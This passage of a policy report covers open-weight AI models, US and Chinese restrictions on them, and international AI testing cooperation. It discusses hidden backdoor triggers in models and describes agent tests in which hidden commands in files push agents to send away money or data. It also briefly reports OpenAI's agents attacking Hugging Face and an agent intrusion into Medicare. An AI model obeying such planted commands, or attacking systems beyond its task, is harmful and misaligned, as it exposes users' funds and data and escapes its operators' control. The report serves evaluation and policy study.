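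A company that downloads K3 is in a weaker position than that inspector, because it usually doesn't have the training data. It can test the model, but triggers may be rare. If a trigger appears in one in 10,000 of the hospital's requests, a test on 500 past cancellations has about a 5% chance of including it (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰).

The experiments are limited evidence about Chinese models. Most used models with four or eight billion parameters, and the researchers chose the triggers themselves. They mixed the poisoned and harmless data in one round of training, so they did not show that a company's own clean data would activate hidden behavior planted earlier. The problem is also not specific to China, since the German experiment worked on a model from Google too. The House committees cite more direct evidence from researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request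 mentioned politically sensitive topics. That looks like a trigger, but it could also be an accidental result of training the models to avoid those topics.

Isolation still limits what a hidden behaviour can do. A scheduling agent that can reach only the booking system might misplace appointments but couldn't pass the waiting list to anyone. Isolation protects much less when the output leaves the closed network. Code that a model writes on a disconnected machine may later run in a bank, so people or other tools need to check it regardless of where the model came from.

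### The July letters and the November report

K3's launch led officials in Washington to consider restrictions, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation (training one model on another's outputs), according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 22 July, the Little Tech Association wrote to the Commerce Secretary and the White House science adviser on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It asked the government to regulate capabilities, users and deployment rather than the publication of weights.

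Two days later, about 25 technology companies and other organisations signed a second letter, which was later republished with many more signatories as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that open weights lower costs and prevent customers from being locked into one supplier. It also argues that defenders need advanced models they can run and study, because attackers already use comparable ones. Hugging Face's experience in July supports this argument, because commercial filters had blocked its investigators. The signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and DoorDash, which signed later, uses Chinese models.

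The developers of closed models did not sign the letter at first. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing reporting on OpenAI and Anthropic, say two of them were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week. Google and OpenAI joined the letter over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

In a post for Anthropic on 27 July, Dario Amodei denied ever asking for a ban. He objects to powerful open weights because nobody can withdraw them, monitor their use or easily add safeguards. He doubts that wide access always favours defenders. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. But he thinks barring American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because the users he worries about are unlikely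 to be legitimate businesses. He wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Anthropic would benefit commercially if open models were weaker, and the first two measures would help weaken them. The case for testing is stronger, because no overseer can stop a model once its weights are released. The two institutes published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline, but neither had the power to delay a Chinese release. Amodei concedes that such testing would need to be global and include China.

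The House report came four months later. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that it makes 12 recommendations. They include an American programme to build open-weight models, systematic evaluation of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. The committees would also bar federal agencies and their contractors from using Chinese models for government work, apart from a few waivers, and keep such models out of the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. These proposals are not law, and they appear to leave Airbnb free to keep using Qwen for customer support unless that work falls under a federal contract.

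The committees' best evidence of a deliberate strategy comes from Chinese sources. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". American agencies also assessed in September that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models.

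Another of the committees' examples supports Amodei's view better than their own. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack shows that open weights can help criminals, but a rule for American contractors wouldn't have stopped it.

The bill of materials looks like the most useful recommendation. A bank that buys Cursor can't decide whether Moonshot's model is acceptable if it doesn't know Cursor uses it. Disclosure would also help a buyer find every affected product if researchers discovered a backdoor in a popular model from any country.

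### China's own limits on releasing weights

The Chinese government has also become warier of letting companies give away their best models. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access. Chinese legal experts had already suggested a tiered system. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, more advanced ones would require a security review, and the most sensitive would be banned from public release or foreign use.

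On 16 October, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). It would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. Technology for generating malicious code would be prohibited and technology for finding vulnerabilities restricted, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Some exporters already have to register in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered for open release and overseas licensing, so Beijing isn't stopping every release.

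*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with Chinese state television said the draft would cover transfers of the technology itself, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American order of June did nearly the reverse by cutting off foreigners' access to a running service. If China stopped releasing weights, foreign customers could still use its newest models, but only as a service operated from China, the option that exposes their data the most. Copies they had already downloaded would keep working but slowly fall behind newer models.

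### The encryption controls of the 1990s

American law in the 1990s treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited its sale abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, while American companies complained about lost sales. By 2000, the government had lifted most of the controls. People usually conclude that governments can't contain software that anyone can copy for almost nothing. Open weights are also easy to copy.

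The comparison with American encryption controls fits China's draft better than the House proposals. The draft and the encryption controls both try to stop a technology from leaving the country, whereas the House committees want to restrict the use of a technology at home. Restrictions on use are easier to enforce, because a contractor caught using a banned model could lose its contracts even if the weights are available everywhere.

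Even for exports, the encryption precedent is weaker than it first appears. Encryption programs ran on ordinary personal computers, but K3 needs dozens of expensive chips, so governments can influence its use through cloud companies and chip sales. A model may also be outdated within a year, whereas a good encryption method can stay useful for decades, so a government can regain some control by withholding the next version, although it can't recall the last one. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that export controls that eventually fail can still do harm for years.

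Encryption is also easier for outsiders to check than open weights are. Experts could study a published encryption method line by line, which helped people trust it. The technology companies' letter makes a similar claim for open weights by comparing them to open-source software. Open weights do allow much more testing than a closed service does, but nobody can yet read trillions of numbers and rule out a backdoor.

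### What exclusion would cost

The House committees base their warning about cost on telecommunications, where Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American networks. They argue that models could be harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products.

DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately in most other uses. If five engineers, each costing $20,000 a month, spent all six months on that system, the work would cost $600,000. Software is often quicker to replace than radio equipment on thousands of towers, if the company knows where the software is used.

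The running costs could be larger. Airbnb's two Qwen systems handle about 330,000 tasks a day, or 120 million a year. If an American replacement cost one cent more per task, Airbnb would pay an extra $1.2 million a year. If it cost ten cents more, the extra would be $12 million. Airbnb could afford either, but a start-up with the same volume of work might not be able to.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a general ban would also invite retaliation and weaken competition. It compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice at home while Chinese makers gained ground abroad. Three of Brookings' donors, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the July letter. The House proposals are narrower than a general ban, so they should do less harm, but contractors may drop Chinese models from all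 their work to avoid mistakes. The Pentagon's designation created the same risk for Claude.

Allied users could lose a fallback if American cloud companies stopped hosting Chinese models. A European hospital that rented K3 from one of these companies would lose access to it, and an American export order could cut off the hospital's first-choice model as well. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store lawfully obtained weights themselves and keep enough computing capacity to run them. The hospital's integrator could do this more cheaply with a smaller open-weight model that needs only a few machines.

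## Joint testing and research across borders

A hospital that wants to use a foreign AI model can rarely test it thoroughly itself. Several governments run institutes that do this work, and ten such institutes and offices have cooperated through an international network since 2024. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 both belong to the network, but China has no member. The network has made progress on how to test AI agents, although no member has to act on another's findings.

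### From safety institutes to a measurement network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (2024) described the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

The members learned to test together in stages. Just before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot to see whether joint testing could work. According to a summary by Korea AISI, the pilot used standard benchmarks on one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and showed that the institutes needed to align their methods. A second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages and found that translations were imperfect, scoring was partly subjective and automatic scoring had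 limits. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member except the United States as a participant.

In December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute described the change as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

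According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed at a meeting in San Diego that evaluators should state what a test is for, publish their methods so that others can repeat the test, report uncertainty and consider different languages. They didn't settle whether a test should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm, or how much to publish about dangerous abilities. The agreed principles don't set an acceptable level of risk, which each government still decides for itself.

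In July 2026, the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping logs. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that further guidance will focus particularly on agents.

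### Testing agents in nine languages

The network had already tested agents in its third and largest exercise, and published the results in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the full report. Again, every member except the United States took part, though the exercise used an American institute's version of one benchmark. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led tests on hacking.

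For fraud and leaks, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Most came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Each agent had simulated tools, for example for reading a file or sending money. The tasks put it in one of three situations:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history, and the agent should refuse.
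- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden command to send away money or private data. The agent should ignore the command.
- The user's request is harmless but risky to carry out carelessly. If two contacts have the same name, the agent should ask which one should get the message.

Singapore ran each task once per language on two models, which the report does not name. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller and had open weights. People at the participating institutes then read what the agent had done at each step and marked it as a pass or a fail.

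| Tasks passed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average across languages | 46% | 23% |
| Lowest and highest language | 33% and 57% | 14% and 35% |
| English | 57% | 24% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |

These rates are low, but an agent could fail without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. In the previous exercise, which tested conversation, the best pass rates reached about 99%. The models and tasks were different, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

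The differences between languages are also uncertain. A score of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Model A's ten-point gap between English and Farsi amounts to only 15 tasks (89 passes against 74), and a second run might have changed it.

The Canadian institute reported that agents often began a harmful task in Farsi but left it half done because they had trouble with the translated tools. Hidden commands also worked less well in Farsi than in English, probably because the models were worse at following them. The institute therefore expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A tester who didn't read Farsi could easily have thought the models were being cautious when they were failing at the task.

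The exercise also tested whether AI models can replace the human markers. Depending on the language, the better of two AI judges disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless.

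### How method changed the scores

In the hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU institutes varied the method to see how the scores changed. They ran two open models, E and F, on two sets of puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Intercode has 79 puzzles, and Cybench has 40 harder ones. By default, the institutes gave each model ten attempts at a puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and they changed one setting at a time.

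| What they changed | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Intercode or Cybench | The largest effect; both models did much worse on Cybench |
| Temperature (how random the model's choice of words is), from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost none |
| Wording of the instructions | No significant effect |
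| Removing one software tool | No significant effect |

The report's closing summary attributes the temperature effect to Model F, but its detailed results consistently show it in Model E. The models probably differed because two other settings stopped Model F from choosing very improbable words at any temperature. Two institutes could therefore report the same temperature but run different tests if these other settings differ.

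The rule for counting successes can matter even more. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same with 45. If a model solves a puzzle on 30% of attempts, an institute that reports the average would give it 30%, while one that requires at least one success in ten attempts would expect it to pass 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Counting any success suits judging the risk from an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, while the average suits a hospital that needs the right answer straight away.

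Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The puzzles were still solvable in other ways, so these figures don't measure how many points the models lost. But if one institute had fixed the faults and another hadn't, Model F might have looked more capable in the first country than in the second.

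### What a shared result permits

An institute can use another member's result to save work or to justify a closer look. If Singapore found that an agent leaks passwords in Hindi, Canada could rerun the same tasks in Farsi without designing a new test. The EU's AI Office, which helped run the hacking tests, could use the same methods when it evaluates a model under the AI Act. Singapore's finding would give the Office a reason to question the developer, but the Office would have to use its own powers to restrict the model in Europe, and Singapore couldn't overrule it if it did nothing.

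Even this limited use requires knowing which model the institutes tested. The first two exercises used named models, but the report on the third doesn't name them, so a hospital can't tell whether its scheduling agent runs on Model A. Leaving the models unnamed was reasonable for an exercise meant to improve methods, but it would be much less reasonable for routine testing, because nobody could act on the results.

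Agreement between many institutes can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Singapore ran all the main fraud and leak tests, and the other institutes graded the records it produced, so a flaw in its simulated tools would have affected every country's grades. The network already has two testing programs, Inspect from the UK and Moonshot from Singapore. For a model that might do serious harm, it would be worth having two institutes run the same tasks independently, one with each program.

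### Safety research between rivals

Cooperation is harder when the partners are rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks. Joint safety research might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways, and it might help the rival catch up. It might also reveal secrets about things other than AI, such as weaknesses in the power grid. Finally, it might let the rival do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

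They apply these risks to four areas of research:

| Area | Example | Main reasons for its rating |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (safer) | Confirming how much computing a training run used | It can check a claim without revealing much else, though inspectors might see a data centre's security |
| Protocols (safer) | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | It mostly writes down what both sides already know, though each may push rules that suit its own companies |
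| Infrastructure (riskier) | Sharing a research computing centre | A partner could use the machines for something else or tamper with them |
| Evaluations (riskier) | Measuring a model's hacking ability | Techniques that draw out a dangerous ability can also help a rival build it |

The case for verification relies partly on an arms control precedent. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side could look for what the treaty covered without seeing everything. An AI agreement could similarly allow checks on how much computing a training run used without exposing the model. The technology for this was still at an early stage in 2025. A rival that helped develop it might also build in a way to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it in the open and paying people who find flaws.

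The paper compares only the risks of each area and leaves the benefits for later research. This matters because risk and usefulness may go together. Protocols are safe partly because they contain little new knowledge, and the riskiest evaluations may be the most useful. The paper also comes from researchers at Western institutions, and the Chinese government might rank the areas differently. For example, it could object more strongly to verification if inspections revealed how it obtains its chips.

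A common procedure for incidents still looks like a good place to start. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare intrusion sat unnoticed for a day and a half in an Australian inbox for public tips, even though the United States and Australia are allies. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's systems, an agreed contact and form of notice could save days without either side sharing anything about its models.

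Researchers have cooperated more than governments have. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. Western and Chinese academics have also discussed verification at a meeting in Venice. The American and Chinese governments held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Both countries also contributed to a 30-country scientific report on AI safety. In 2026, the main official setting for discussions between them was the UN Security Council, where both have permanent seats. The Council discussed AI in September and November. Such debates can prepare for technical work but don't replace it.

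### What separation would cost

Co-authorship gives a rough idea of what the United States would lose by cutting these ties. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook the UK in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Suppose 10% had a Chinese co-author, and Americans would have written half of those papers anyway. A complete break would then reduce the number of American safety papers by about 5%.

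A count of papers probably understates the loss, because a few papers matter far more than the rest. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's laboratory in China introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. If the two countries had cut research ties a year earlier, this work might have been delayed everywhere. However, an American official could use the same example to argue for separation, since the laboratory also helped China's AI industry grow. Separation does the least harm where research mainly improves capabilities that a government doesn't want its rival to have, and the most where both countries need the result, as with methods for containing agents.

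Testing in other languages gives a more direct estimate. If an institute had no speakers of a language and relied on the better AI judge, its grades would differ from those of human markers on 23 to 56 of the 156 tasks (15 to 36%). The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Any country could hire speakers of these languages, but some of the network's members already have them, along with local knowledge of fraud.

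Separation can also happen inside a single laboratory. The US order of June 2026 initially barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models.

### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

In November 2026, two initiatives tried to extend this kind of cooperation to more countries and to the companies. Emmanuel Macron hosted the first, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed the second in Barbados at the end of a special summit on AI safety.

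| | Paris Call, 9 November | UN proposal, 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who supports it | Governments, AI companies and some research groups | The Secretary-General, who is asking all UN members to join |
| Testing | A common framework and comparable published results | Shared, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems |
| Incidents | Rapid alerts and common categories | More openness about serious incidents and near misses |
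| Oversight | National authorities, with outside evaluators | Credible, independent international oversight |
| Deadline | None | A framework within a year |
| Legal force | None | None unless states agree to it |

The list of signatories has changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and remains open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not.

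Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. The two governments with the most power over frontier developers are therefore missing. The participation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft partly makes up for this, because a company can carry out many of the promises without its government.

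The most concrete promise is that developers who signed will build ways to stop their models, including during training and internal use, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The promise covers only models within a developer's control, so it excludes weights that others have downloaded. It also gives outsiders no right to order a shutdown. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in practice they may decide when that is themselves. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and the signatories set no common limit on how risky a model may be.

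Guterres's proposal is more ambitious because it includes international oversight. The day after the summit, he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and hold companies to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. But a Secretary-General can't make states negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His successor will have to persuade the United States and China to take part in most of the work.

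The Paris signatories want the network of institutes to make test results more comparable and easier for other countries to use. Many countries would also need machines and trained staff to run their own tests. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips, paid for by governments, businesses and philanthropies. Countries without a frontier developer could then choose what to test, as Kenya did when it wrote its own fraud tasks.
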